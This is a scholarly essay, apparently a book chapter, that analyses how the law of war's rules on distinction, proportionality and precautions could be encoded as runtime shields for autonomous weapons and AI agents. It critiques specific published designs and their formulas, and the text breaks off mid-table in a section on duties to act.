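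This is a good answer to the claim about mind-reading, but the predicate is still hard to define. The ICRC notes that states disagree about what a white flag means. Belgium and France, among others, treat it as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to talk. Better image recognition would not resolve that disagreement. The ICRC also worries that a sensor may have difficulty distinguishing a soldier who is putting down a rifle to surrender from one who is about to shoulder it.

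Whether a wounded enemy is protected depends partly on what the attacker could have known, because Article 41 covers anyone who "should be recognized" as *hors de combat*. Wood compares an infantryman clearing a trench, who can hear screams and look at each enemy before firing, with a pilot who strafes the same trench at high speed. The infantryman will often have to spare a wounded enemy whom the pilot could lawfully hit. The predicate can therefore be true for one attacker and false for another at the same moment.

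Taken alone, this would give an army a reason to fit cheaper cameras, because a weapon that detects fewer protected people would have to spare fewer of them. Article 57 limits the loophole by requiring those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. But "feasible" is also open-textured, and an engineer has to interpret it when choosing the camera.

### The ethical governor

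In 2009, the roboticist Ronald Arkin and two colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology described the ethical governor, the first detailed proposal for a shield of this kind. As Schieman (2022) explains in *LAWS and the Law*, Arkin argues that a robot would be an improvement if it broke the law less often than human soldiers, who sometimes break it out of fear, anger or frustration.

The governor took its name from the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. It is a post-shield, a separate component between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out. In the prototype, which ran in simulation, it worked as follows:

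1. The perception system assigns each possible target a class, such as "combatant", and a degree of certainty.
2. The governor compares the certainty with a threshold that someone has set for the mission. If it is high enough, the governor records a fact, *TargetDiscriminated*.
3. It adds other facts, for example that the target is inside the designated kill zone or close to a hospital.
4. It checks the prohibitions, which come from the law of war and from the mission's rules of engagement. If any of them applies, it blocks the attack.
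5. If none applies, it looks for an obligation to attack, such as an order to engage enemy convoys. Without one, it also blocks the attack.
6. If both checks succeed, it chooses a weapon and a firing position, using a calculation of proportionality.

Because of this order, the governor holds fire when the rules don't cover a situation, since no obligation applies. Its designers thus avoided treating the absence of a prohibition as permission to kill. They also stored the law-of-war constraints separately from the mission's rules and required two people to authorize any change to them.

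The second step is less reassuring because it discards the perception system's uncertainty. Suppose the system is 93% certain that a man is a combatant. The governor records him as a combatant if the threshold is 90%, but not if it is 95%. Either way, the later logic receives only true or false, without the remaining 7% of uncertainty. Whoever sets the threshold therefore decides what "doubt" means in Article 50, since the treaty gives no number.

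### A cemetery on the map

In one of the test scenarios, an unmanned aircraft discovers a group of enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery. The soldiers are inside the kill zone and the system has identified them with enough certainty. The control software, which the researchers had set to attack every enemy it identified, proposes to fire. The governor then applies this prohibition:

*TargetDiscriminated* and *TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark*.

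Since the system's data list the cemetery as a cultural landmark, both conditions are true. The governor blocks the attack and reports the reason.

This outcome doesn't follow from the treaty alone, though many people would welcome it. Article 53 of the Protocol protects historic monuments, works of art and places of worship that "constitute the cultural or spiritual heritage of peoples". Some cemeteries surely qualify, but an ordinary municipal one may not. The logic doesn't distinguish between the two. Whoever labelled the site settled the question, perhaps without realizing it was a legal one. If they had labelled it "open ground", this prohibition would not have applied.

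The proximity condition also changes the rule. Article 53 prohibits acts of hostility *directed against* protected sites, while the governor prohibits attacks on targets *near* them. The constraint is over-inclusive in Schauer's terms, because it would protect an enemy mortar crew that had set up behind a cathedral, even though the same article forbids using such sites to support the military effort. Commanders often adopt rules stricter than the law, and may have good reasons to do so here. But the prototype lists the laws of war as the constraint's origin, so an operator who read the explanation would mistake a policy for a legal requirement.

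### A legal test in the wrong half

*Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* (Zurek, Kwik and van Engers, 2023) describes a later design that separates perception from law more carefully. The design is based on the steps that NATO commanders follow when they choose targets. A "cognitive" part lists the available attacks, predicts their results and evaluates them. A "reasoning" part then checks that an attack passes all five explicit tests: no other target would offer a similar advantage with less harm to civilians, the attack is proportionate, it minimizes harm, it meets the commander's goals, and it respects weapons treaties.

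Zurek and colleagues separate the legal tests from the cognitive part to keep the tests transparent, so that people can later establish why the system approved an attack. They accept less transparency in the cognitive part, which may rely heavily on machine learning.

Distinction belongs to the cognitive part, not to the five tests. It is a function that removes attacks on unlawful targets from the list of possible attacks. Zurek and colleagues assume that this function is available, but acknowledge that it would need sophisticated recognition of objects and situations. They expect it to be easier to build a function that tells military aircraft from civilian ones than one that identifies direct participation in hostilities.

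This simplification is reasonable in a model of the whole process, but an actual shield designed this way would leave the most basic legal question, whether a person may be attacked, to the half of the system that nobody has to be able to explain. If the system killed a man who was carrying food to a group of fighters, investigators could reconstruct the proportionality test line by line, but they might find only a score, with no reason for treating him as a lawful target.

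Schieman also warns that a classifier trained on examples of lawful attacks has no explicit rule against targeting civilians. At best it learns an approximation that agrees with the rule in most of the cases it has seen. The difference may appear only in a situation unlike the training data, which is also where open texture makes it unclear how the rule applies.

One remedy is to separate perception from legal classification. The perception system would report only plain facts, such as "carries a long object" or "entered the building with armed men", and explicit rules would determine whether these amount to direct participation. Investigators could then see which legal reading the system had applied. The rules would still need facts about purpose that perception can't supply, but it would at least be clear when those facts were missing.

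### Nineteen fighters and twenty others

Even where everyone agrees on what a fighter is, a seemingly accurate system can make a great many mistakes. Suppose 1,000 people live in a town and 20 of them are fighters. A system detects 95% of the fighters and wrongly flags only 2% of everyone else. It correctly identifies 0.95 × 20 = 19 fighters, and wrongly identifies 0.02 × 980 = 19.6 other people, or about 20. The probability that a flagged person is a fighter is

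19 / (19 + 19.6) ≈ 49%.

Even a small error rate produces many mistaken identifications when a system screens a large number of civilians. The same system therefore performs very differently depending on the base rate, the share of fighters in the population.

| Place | Fighters among 1,000 people | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Flagged people who are fighters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town | 20 | 19 | 20 | 49% |
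| Contested village | 200 | 190 | 16 | 92% |
| Military camp | 800 | 760 | 4 | 99% |

A threshold that is strict enough for the camp could therefore be too lax for the town. The ethical governor allows a different threshold for each mission, which helps if the person setting it knows roughly how many fighters to expect.

Better sensors also help. If the rate of false alarms fell from 2% to 0.1%, the system would wrongly flag about one person in the town instead of 20. Looking twice helps somewhat, but the system is likely to repeat its mistake, because a man whose shovel resembles a rifle at noon is still carrying the shovel five minutes later. Requiring both looks to agree would reduce the false identifications to 0.02 × 0.02 × 980, or fewer than one, if the two errors were independent.

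Now suppose another 30 people in the town carry supplies to the fighters. One lawyer thinks this is direct participation, and another thinks it is too remote from any particular attack. The town contains 50 lawful targets on the first view and 20 on the second, at least while the deliveries are going on. Tracking every delivery with a perfect sensor would not settle the disagreement.

The disagreement also affects the accuracy figures. A system that finds 19 of the 20 fighters and none of the carriers has a detection rate of 95% on the narrow reading and 38% on the broad one. Engineers need labelled test data to measure accuracy, and labelling the data requires answering the legal question. If a manufacturer trains and tests its system on the broad reading, the system may kill a carrier, and that will count as a success in the test report.

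### Weapons and their uses

Wood thinks that much of this debate wrongly starts by asking whether a weapon can distinguish civilians from combatants. Rifles, grenades and bombs can't, and the law doesn't require them to, because distinction governs how combatants use weapons. If a weapon can't reliably make that distinction, this limits where combatants may lawfully deploy it but doesn't make the weapon itself unlawful.

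Wood's main example is an enemy command centre in a city, with five to ten civilians among its staff. The attacker can destroy the building with a guided bomb that will kill everyone inside, and Wood stipulates that this would be proportionate. Alternatively, the attacker can send in a small armed drone that recognizes uniforms well and weapons less well. It will kill the soldiers and probably three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood argues that the attacker may use the drone, and must, because the law requires attackers to choose the feasible means that does less harm to civilians.

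One objection is that the bomb kills the cleaner incidentally, whereas the drone selects the cleaner and shoots. Wood answers that a drone isn't an agent and can't attack anybody. A person directed the drone at the command centre, just as they would have directed the bomb, and the drone carries out the process that person started.

Whether using the drone is lawful depends on what counts as one attack, though it would be strange if the law favored a weapon that kills ten civilians over one that kills four. The ICRC holds that an autonomous weapon makes a separate attack each time it selects and engages a specific person or object. Each attack begins when a human activates the weapon, and each must comply with the law on its own. On that view, the drone makes several unlawful attacks inside the building, and the commander expected them, whereas on Wood's view there is one lawful attack with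 incidental casualties.

The Protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", which fits both views. This definition caused less trouble when a person normally chose each target and also fired at it. Autonomous weapons separate choosing from firing, much as medical technology separated the roles of a mother, and the old usage doesn't settle which one matters. A shield's designer must decide, because the shield has to evaluate *lawfulTarget* either once for the building or again for every person the drone encounters. Evaluating it for every person satisfies both views if the predicate is accurate, but it isn't accurate when the drone confuses mops with rifles.

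### Keeping to the plain cases

Prakken's advice to find a policy that complies with a vague norm, without settling its full meaning, suits distinction better than it suits driving. Excessive caution can be unlawful on the road, but distinction only forbids attacks, so a weapon that holds fire can't violate it. Wood describes one such policy for conflicts where fighters wear no uniform: treat everybody as a civilian until there is conclusive evidence of direct participation, such as someone aiming a weapon at friendly troops. The policy misses most lookouts and couriers, which puts the army that adopts it at a disadvantage.

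The ICRC, which also insists on human judgement about each attack's lawfulness, wants a treaty with stricter limits. The treaty would ban autonomous weapons from targeting people and let them attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars, and only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. The ICRC says most existing systems already operate roughly within these limits.

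These limits replace the hardest predicates a shield must evaluate with much easier ones. A warship remains a warship from the weapon's activation until the strike, whatever anybody on board intends. Removing civilians from the area also solves much of the base-rate problem, because a shield that misclassifies 2% of civilians makes no such errors when none are present. Surrendering and wounded soldiers may still be there, however, and the shield would have to recognize, for example, that a tank crew was trying to surrender.

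The limits would block some lawful attacks that would be useful to an army. Wood notes that Russia and Ukraine have used civilian vehicles to carry supplies, evacuate casualties and transport assault troops. A van full of soldiers on their way to an attack is a lawful target, but a shield that allowed attacks only on objects military by nature would block a strike on it, so the army would have to use a weapon that a person aims.

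The test for "military by nature" also involves more than an object's shape, because Article 52(2) requires that destroying the object offer a definite military advantage at the time. If the patriots in Fuller's example had put a tank on their pedestal instead of a truck, a shield that recognized tanks by their outline would allow an attack on the memorial.

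## Proportionality: comparing civilian harm with military advantage

A strike on a lawful target can still be unlawful because of the people near it. If a tank crew parks beside an occupied apartment block, the attacker has to estimate how many residents a bomb would kill, and then decide whether destroying one tank can justify those deaths. For the second step, a shield would need a predicate, *excessive*, that compares the expected harm with the expected advantage. The formula for safe distance worked because all its terms could be expressed in metres and seconds, but civilian deaths and military advantage have no common unit.

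### Three duties

Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I prohibits attacks that may be expected to cause incidental civilian deaths, injuries or damage "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 57 repeats this limit for those who plan or decide on attacks, and adds two duties that are easy to confuse with it. Attackers must take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods to avoid or at least minimize incidental harm. If several military objectives offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one they expect to endanger civilians least.

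Suppose an army wants to interrupt supplies that cross a river. Bombing the road bridge at noon would probably kill 12 civilians, and bombing it at night would kill 3. Destroying a rail junction instead would delay the supplies for about as long and kill 1. Twelve deaths may not be excessive if the supplies sustain a major offensive, but the noon attack still breaks the duty to minimize harm if the army can wait until dark. The night attack breaks the duty to choose the less harmful target. If the supplies are only a few crates of dress uniforms, the strike on the junction may be excessive even though it is the least harmful option available.

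The dispute over what counts as one attack matters here too, because the rule weighs the harm from a specific attack, as EJIL: Talk!'s *Joint Symposium* points out. If an army fires ten missiles at a base and each is likely to kill two civilians, a shield could assess each missile separately, comparing 2 deaths with the value of its target, or assess all ten together, comparing 20 deaths with the value of the whole base.

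The duties apply both to a strike that staff officers plan for weeks and to one that a pilot decides on in seconds. According to Chatham House (2018), the information that counts as reasonably available and the precautions that count as feasible differ between the two. Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, suggests how software might handle "feasible". A precaution could count as not feasible if it conflicts sharply with military needs and its chance of preventing harm is below, for example, 20%. A warning that conflicted sharply with those needs and had a 15% chance of saving 40 people would then not be feasible, although it would save six on average, while a delay that was certain to save one person would be.

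An attacker must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the harm would be excessive. The system in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices* (Kwik, Zurek and van Engers) therefore repeats its tests until the weapon can no longer be recalled. A shield that checked only the original plan would not account for a school bus that arrived ten minutes later.

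### The reasonable commander

No treaty defines "excessive". Lawyers usually ask what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available before the attack. Zurek and colleagues imagine the enemy's high command meeting in a hotel with civilians inside, or in a museum full of art. They accept that equally reasonable commanders might disagree about whether to strike, and that either decision would be lawful as long as the weighing was not unreasonable. The legal test therefore allows more than one answer in cases where a predicate would return only one.

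In 2000, a committee reported to the prosecutor of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia on NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia, which killed about 500 civilians. The committee thought some proportionality cases were easy. People knitting socks for soldiers in a refugee camp would not justify bombing it, but an army may bomb an ammunition dump even if a farmer is ploughing nearby. For cases between these extremes, the committee thought a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander were unlikely to assign the same relative values to military advantage and civilian injury. It expected commanders with different training and experience to disagree in close cases too, but still left the valuation to the "reasonable commander".

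The committee then applied this to the bombing of Serbia's state television building in Belgrade, which killed between 10 and 17 people. It concluded that, if the station was a lawful target, the toll was high but not clearly disproportionate. It didn't say how many deaths would have been clearly disproportionate.

Later efforts haven't produced a number either. Experts met in 2016 to clarify the rule, and the ICRC's *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities* records their discussion, but Vestner finds that they clarified little. An ICRC commentary had suggested that no military advantage can justify very extensive civilian losses. That would have given programmers at least an upper limit, but critics object that it replaces the treaty's word "excessive" with "extensive".

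Armed forces already calculate one side of the comparison, the expected civilian harm. The American method for estimating collateral damage, which Vestner describes, uses weapons data and past observations to predict how many civilians a strike may kill or injure, and sorts strikes into five levels of risk. The commander then decides whether the number is acceptable. HCSS's *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), a policy note from a Dutch think tank, describes how armed forces are now adding AI to this process. The designs below automate the comparison itself.

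### The governor's table

The ethical governor, the 2009 prototype that blocked a strike on a funeral, makes the comparison by looking it up. Someone rates the military necessity of the target from 1 to 5, the software rates the expected collateral damage, and a table supplies the verdict:

| Military necessity | No damage | Low damage | Medium damage | High damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | Allow | Block | Block | Block |
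| 2 | Allow | Allow | Block | Block |
| 3 | Allow | Allow | Allow | Block |
| 4 | Allow | Allow | Allow | Block |
| 5 (highest) | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |

The governor's designers chose these values only for demonstration. Still, nothing in the treaty corresponds to the bottom row. "High" has no upper limit, so the table permits any number of deaths when a target has the highest necessity. The table is useful because a lawyer can read the whole policy in a minute and object to a particular cell.

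The table is part of a search for a weapon and a place to release it:

1. The software starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target.
2. It tries each release position from which that weapon would work, and rejects those that violate a prohibition, such as the one against damaging hospitals.
3. For each remaining position it estimates the "carnage", a combination of casualties and damage to buildings, and keeps the position with the least.
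4. If the table allows that much damage, the search ends. If not, the software tries the next most effective weapon.
5. If no weapon is left, the governor blocks the attack.

In the second test scenario, a simulated aircraft under orders to engage enemy convoys finds one with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. The aircraft carries four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound GBU-12 bombs. The software starts its search with the GBU-12, which the designers' invented data gives a 90% chance of destroying a small convoy. It rejects release positions that would damage the hospital and finds one that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi, and the governor permits the attack.

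This procedure minimizes harm for one weapon at a time. Because the GBU-12 passed, the software never evaluated a Hellfire, which in the same data can harm civilians up to 20 feet away, compared with 2,000 feet for the bomb. A single Hellfire has a 20% chance of destroying the convoy. If the four shots were independent, at least one would succeed about 59% of the time (1 − 0.8⁴). A commander might reasonably think that is too low, or that the bomb's extra 31 percentage points aren't worth the lives of the people in the taxi. Article 57 requires somebody to consider this choice, but the order of the search prevents it.

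The designers who built the table also describe the mission's necessity inconsistently. They call it "relatively low" and rate it 2 when they introduce the mission, but call it "moderate" when they explain the strike on the convoy. If the taxi counts as low damage, the governor allows the attack under either description. But if a full bus stood in its place and counted as medium damage, the governor would block the attack at necessity level 2 and allow it at level 3, which is the middle of the scale and the obvious meaning of "moderate".

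### A ratio and a threshold

Computational models for military decisions still rarely attempt the proportionality assessment, according to Maathuis (2026). The model by Kwik and colleagues is one of the clearest. It assigns each possible attack a number for incidental harm, *IH*, and another for military advantage, *MA*, and treats the attack as proportionate if

*IH* / *MA* ≤ *p*.

If *p* is 0.2, an attack with an advantage of 100 may cause harm of up to 20. An advantage of 1,000 would allow harm of up to 200, so this test also sets no upper limit on harm.

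For the duty to minimize harm, the model selects the attack with the lowest ratio. Suppose an army needs a bridge closed for a week and has three options:

| Option | Advantage | Harm | Harm / advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy the bridge (closed for months) | 100 | 20 | 0.20 |
| Damage one span (closed for a week) | 20 | 5 | 0.25 |
| Crater the approach road (closed for a day) | 10 | 1 | 0.10 |

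Of the first two options, the formula selects destroying the bridge, which causes four times as much harm. Kwik and colleagues have a reason for including advantage in the test, since the law lets commanders reject a precaution that would sacrifice too much of it. If the army needed the bridge closed for months, destroying it could be proper. But the army needs it closed for only a week, and the formula gives the same answer either way. *Technologies of Decision Support and Proportionality in International Humanitarian Law* argues that proportionality has grown from a specific rule into a general search for compromise that remakes other rules "by stealth". The ratio similarly turns a duty to reduce harm into another trade of harm for advantage.

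The third option causes a different problem. The model accepts an attack only if it passes every test, including one for the commander's minimum goals. Cratering the road fails that test because a day isn't enough. The other two options fail the minimization test because cratering the road has a lower ratio. The model therefore rejects all three options. Zurek and colleagues say this result means that no attack can satisfy both the goals and the law, but that is false in this example. A programmer could apply the goals first and then choose the least harmful option that meets them, which is damaging one span.

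The duty to choose between similar targets also changed when it was written as a formula. The treaty's phrase is "a similar military advantage", which Kwik and colleagues write as *MA*₁ ≈ *MA*₂, leaving open how close the values must be. The 2023 version of the model replaces ≈ with =. Two targets worth 100 and 99.9 then don't count as similar, so the test would not exclude the first even if attacking it killed ten more people.

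### A reversed inequality

The proportionality test in the 2023 version has a more serious fault. Zurek and colleagues replace harm with a value called *Civ*, the well-being of civilians, which is inversely proportional to harm. As published, the formula says that an attack passes if

*MA* ≤ *p* × *Civ*.

Let *Civ* be 100 divided by the harm, and let *p* be 1. An attack with a harm of 5 has a *Civ* of 20, so it passes if its advantage is 20 but fails if its advantage is 100. Under this formula, an attack can therefore fail because its advantage is too high, even though a less advantageous attack with the same harm would pass. An attack with no advantage always passes.

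Their prose describes the ordinary rule that an attack is illegal if it causes too much harm relative to the advantage. To match it, the formula should require the *product* of *MA* and *Civ* to be large enough, much as their minimization formula does. The mistake may be more than a misprint. The Asser Institute's *New Working Paper on Computational Modelling of the Proportionality Analysis under IHL* (2022) announced an earlier weighting model by some of the same researchers. In Vestner's account of that model, harm is excessive if the value for civilian life and property is *lower* than the military advantage, which also reverses the rule. This plainly misstates the treaty, but a programmer who trusted the published version would build a shield that enforced the misstatement without raising an error.

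Even the correct ratio can give the wrong answer when the computed military advantage is negative. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) simulates an hour of planning in which people and an AI system weigh suppressing an enemy network against outages in civilian fibre-optic cables. Under high uncertainty, the computed military advantage falls well below zero while the collateral damage stays high. The simulation uses its own model, but if its output went into Kwik and colleagues' test, a harm of 10 and an advantage of −50 would give a ratio of −0.2. That is below any positive *p*, so the software would label the attack legal.

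### Who supplies the numbers

Neither version of the model gives a value for *p*, and neither does the treaty. A value would also mean nothing without the scales used to score harm and advantage. If an army scores advantage out of 1,000 instead of 100 and keeps *p* the same, it permits ten times as much harm.

Zurek and colleagues describe two ways to obtain the scores. Experts can write a formula based on the weapon and the numbers of soldiers, civilians and buildings, or a model can learn to predict the scores people give to many imagined outcomes. Everyone prefers five civilian deaths to ten, but it is much less clear whether the death of a health worker is worse than that of a farmer, or how many hotel guests a museum is worth. The researchers call this valuation the most controversial part of their approach. They cite their 2022 conference paper, *Can a Military Autonomous Device Follow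 International Humanitarian Law?*, whose abstract states that they verified such a system experimentally. But they consider the scores that go into the tests the main difficulty, and confirming that the tests run correctly doesn't make those scores right.

The choice of scorers would matter a great deal. Petrova (2026), in *Political ideology shapes views on acceptable civilian casualties in war*, reports six studies with thousands of Israeli and American participants. In most of them, participants read about a country defending itself that planned to strike a military headquarters in a populated area, and gave the largest number of unintended civilian deaths they would find morally acceptable. Right-leaning participants gave higher numbers than left-leaning ones, even when both countries were fictional. Telling people what others on their own side thought didn't change their answers. A model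 that learned from such scores would reproduce the scorers' politics, and its output would be a number with no sign of where it came from.

The choice of which advantages to count also matters. As Vestner describes it, the earlier weighting model includes ground gained, disruption of the enemy, the safety of the attacker's own troops and lower enemy morale. Under the treaty, only "concrete and direct" advantage counts, and lawyers could argue at length about whether morale qualifies. A programmer who gives morale a weight settles that question for every later strike.

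How to treat small risks is also a legal choice, though it looks like a technical one. The model multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and sums the results, but leaves out outcomes that have no reasonable chance of occurring. Suppose the cut-off is 5%, and a strike has a 4% chance of hitting a school and killing the 200 pupils inside. The software would count no deaths from that risk, although the expected number is eight.

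### Balancing in constitutional law

Constitutional lawyers have argued about numerical balancing for decades. The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy proposed the best-known formula, for cases in which a measure protects one principle by interfering with another:

weight = (*I*₁ × *W*₁ × *R*₁) / (*I*₂ × *W*₂ × *R*₂).

*I*₁ is how seriously the measure interferes with the first principle, and *I*₂ is how seriously omitting the measure would interfere with the second. Alexy grades both as light (1), moderate (2) or serious (4). *W* is the importance of each principle in the abstract. *R* is the reliability of the factual assumptions, which is 1 if they are certain and ½ if they are only plausible. The first principle prevails if the result is above 1, the second prevails if it is below 1, and the legislature may choose if it is exactly 1.

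One of Alexy's examples is a German law that made tobacco companies print health warnings. The warnings interfere only lightly with the companies' freedom to do business, while the danger to health is serious. If the two principles are equally important and the facts are certain, the weight is 1/4, so the law stands. A complete ban on tobacco would interfere seriously, so the weight would be 4/4 = 1 and the legislature could choose. If it were only plausible that the ban would protect health, the weight would be 4 / (4 × ½) = 2, and the ban would be unconstitutional.

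The usual objection is that the two sides are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures both. Lawyers make the same objection about war. Vestner quotes a remark that military advantage and civilian casualties are like "apples and oranges", and also quotes the American *Law of War Manual*, which calls them "unlike quantities and values". Alexy answers that a court doesn't compare health with business directly. It compares how much each matters from the point of view of the constitution, which binds both parties. This works fairly well for a country with one constitution and a court that interprets it. It works less well for two armies at war, because the treaty they share doesn't specify how much a bridge matters, and each side wants the other to lose.

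Civilian harm and military advantage can sometimes be compared without a common unit. For example, a few pairs of socks can't justify bombing a refugee camp. But the lack of a common unit counts against the fine distinctions a numerical threshold requires, such as between 20 deaths and 21.

Alexy's formula would in any case be the wrong test for an attack. It determines which of two principles weighs more, so its dividing line is 1. The treaty's test is whether harm is *excessive*, and it doesn't say that an attack becomes unlawful once the harm slightly outweighs the advantage. Kwik and colleagues reflect this by leaving *p* open. Constitutional courts also usually ask, within the same proportionality test, whether a milder measure would have worked as well, while the Protocol makes that a separate duty. A three-grade scale would put an attack that kills five people and one that kills five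 hundred in the same "serious" category, much as the governor's table does with "high". Alexy allows finer scales, but someone would have to decide where each grade begins.

### How far experts agree

If experts broadly agreed on particular cases, a programmer could infer a value of *p* from their answers. *Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020) tested whether experts agree. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, the researchers questioned 289 academics from 11 countries who specialize in the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 American citizens. Each participant read two wartime scenarios and answered questions about how much civilian harm would be legitimate.

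De Wijze and colleagues judged the answers on whether people agreed with each other, responded to the relevant factors, and resisted bias. Unlike the lay participants, the academics and officers understood the principle in the abstract and responded well to the relevant factors. But neither group came reasonably close to agreement. Israeli officers accepted fewer civilian casualties than American officers. Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, told the Israel Democracy Institute that the team had hoped experts would help them find the coefficient that converts military value into a permitted number of deaths, "but they couldn't".

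These cases were hypothetical, and officers on a real operation have legal advisers and shared rules of engagement, which may bring their decisions closer together. Officers who disagree about the acceptable number of deaths can also still agree about extreme cases. Suppose five officers would accept at most 2, 5, 10, 30 and 80 deaths to destroy the same headquarters. All five would approve a strike expected to kill one person and reject one expected to kill a hundred. At 20 deaths, two would approve and three would refuse. This pattern fits the NATO committee's account of easy and close cases.

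A later article by three of the researchers, *In Bello Proportionality*, argues that the disagreement casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance. It proposes understanding proportionality through virtue ethics, which starts from the character of the person who decides. This doesn't help in building a shield, because a shield needs a threshold, and on this sceptical view any threshold is just one person's opinion.

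One could also conclude that a fixed threshold is overdue. At present, how many civilian deaths are permitted depends partly on which officer is on duty. With a published *p*, armies would treat similar cases alike, and people could criticize and change the threshold. Vestner expects the use of AI to push the law in this direction, because armies must specify for software what they have so far left to judgement.

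Consistency is a serious argument for fixing *p*, but a fixed *p* doesn't by itself make officers agree. If *p* is 0.2, an officer who scores the headquarters at 50 may kill 10 people, while one who scores it at 150 may kill 30. To prevent this, the army would have to fix the value of every kind of target too, and would meet the same disagreement there. A fixed error is also worse than a scattered one in one important respect, because a *p* that is too high is too high in every strike. The army that sets *p* also doesn't answer to the civilians who live near its targets, whereas in traffic a regulator who answers to all road users can set the braking parameter.

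A threshold is easier to defend if it only blocks attacks. An army could set it at the lowest limit on civilian deaths that any of its experienced officers would choose, which is 2 in the example, and send every strike above that to a person. As with distinction, blocking too many strikes can't break the rule. But if the most cautious officer accepts no civilian deaths, the shield stops every strike near civilians, and commanders will soon want to switch it off. A strike within the threshold could still be unlawful, because two deaths are excessive if the target has no military value or a less harmful weapon would work.

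Amichai Cohen, a law professor at the Israel Democracy Institute, concludes from the study that armies should concentrate on the process before an attack and the investigation afterwards. Parts of that process are easy to express as predicates. A shield can check whether someone has estimated the civilian harm within the past hour, compared at least two weapons and recorded why the less destructive one wouldn't work. It can hold back any strike that lacks those entries, whatever the value of *p*.

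## Exceptions, conflicts and duties that arise after a breach

Even a shield that evaluated *lawfulTarget*, *excessive* and every other predicate correctly couldn't enforce every norm built from them. A shield stops actions, but some norms require the agent to act. Other norms have exceptions that have their own exceptions, or apply only after somebody has broken another norm. These difficulties come from the logical form of the norms, so better sensors and sharper definitions won't remove them.

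### What a shield can enforce by blocking

The shields of Alshiekh and colleagues enforce safety properties, in which every violation happens at an identifiable moment. For example, "The agent may not pay more than €5,000 without a signature" is a safety property because a single unsigned payment above that amount breaks it, and nothing that happens later undoes the breach.

In 2000 the computer scientist Fred Schneider studied monitors that track what a program has done so far, have no information about what it might do next, and can intervene only by shutting it down. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) explains that such monitors can enforce exactly the safety properties. Other researchers then designed edit automata, which can also hold an action back and release it later. *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (2018) says these can enforce some requirements that are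 not safety properties.

Holding an action back doesn't help when it must take effect immediately and can't be reversed. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) studies this case for AI agents that send emails, transfer money and call other software. Ray wants the shield to be sound, meaning that it lets no violation through, as with Cano Córdoba's correct shields. It must also be transparent, meaning that if all of an agent's proposals comply, the shield lets them through unchanged.

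Ray takes the predicates as given and considers any norm that permits at least one course of action. A sound and transparent shield exists for it if and only if the norm is a safety property and the shield's automaton can recognize every history that doesn't yet contain a violation. Ray proves one direction by constructing a shield that runs the automaton and blocks each action that would complete a violation. For the other direction, if the norm is not a safety property, some course of events violates it even though the agent could still have complied after every step. A transparent shield must allow each step because the agent may still comply, so it allows the whole violation.

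Ray's example is a rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. Suppose the agent pays a supplier on Monday and never confirms. It breaks the rule, but not on any particular day. Blocking the payment on Monday would also stop an agent that was going to confirm on Tuesday. A transparent shield can't send the confirmation itself either, because it must not interfere with an agent that might still send one. An edit automaton could hold the payment until the agent proposed the confirmation, and a company might well accept that delay.

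The requirement about the automaton concerns memory. For example, to enforce a daily limit on transfers to each recipient, the shield needs a running total for each one. Richer memory makes a specification harder to analyse. If the rules can use two counters that go down as well as up, no algorithm can always tell whether a set of them would ever block anything. Ray shows that spending limits and bans on acting after a user withdraws permission avoid this problem.

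### Duties to act

The law of war has a duty much like Ray's payment rule. After an engagement, the parties must search for the wounded and care for them without delay. Suppose an agent directs both armed drones and rescue vehicles, and an encoder writes the duty as "after every attack, someone eventually treats the wounded". A shield can't enforce this rule by blocking actions, and it can't hold an attack in a buffer until someone has treated the people the attack will wound.

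A deadline turns the duty into a safety property. If "eventually" becomes "within 60 minutes", a violation happens at a definite moment. How much this helps depends on whether the deadline counts actions or time. If the agent had to send a rescue vehicle before it took three other actions, the shield could allow two other actions and then block everything except the rescue. It can't hold off a 60-minute deadline this way, because time passes whatever it blocks. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) points out that a safeguard can suppress only events that the system controls.

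Ray's theorem does not cover this problem because it assumes that a blocked action has no effect on the world and so cannot violate a norm. That is reasonable for a prohibition, but an agent can breach a duty of care by doing nothing. If the agent never proposes a rescue, the shield can block all its other proposals for an hour and still count as sound, even if the wounded bleed to death in that time.

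The shield could instead treat the duty as it treated the wage rule, and allow an attack only if a rescue vehicle is certain to arrive within 60 minutes. It would then block some attacks after which help would have come in time anyway. Or the shield could itself send the vehicle at the last possible moment, but then it would have to be able to start actions as well as stop them. Either way, somebody has to choose the 60-minute limit, since "without delay" doesn't specify one.

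### Exceptions to exceptions

Many legal rules hold only until an exception defeats them. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, gives the example of a driver who may not proceed at a red light but may turn right if it is safe. In some places a sign can take that permission away again. The rules are then:

1. If the light is red, the car must not proceed.
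2. If the light is red and the car can safely turn right, it may do so.
3. If a sign bans turning on red, the car must not turn on red.

Defeasible deontic logic, a formal language for such rules, has three kinds of rule. A strict rule allows no exceptions, and the encoder needs one here to state that turning right counts as proceeding. Rules 1 and 3 are defeasible. Rule 2 is a defeater, which can prevent a conclusion but can't establish one. The encoder also ranks conflicting rules, here placing rule 3 above rule 2. A duty holds if some applicable rule supports it and each applicable rule against it loses to a stronger one.

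| Situation at a red light | Applicable rules | Result |
|---|---|---|
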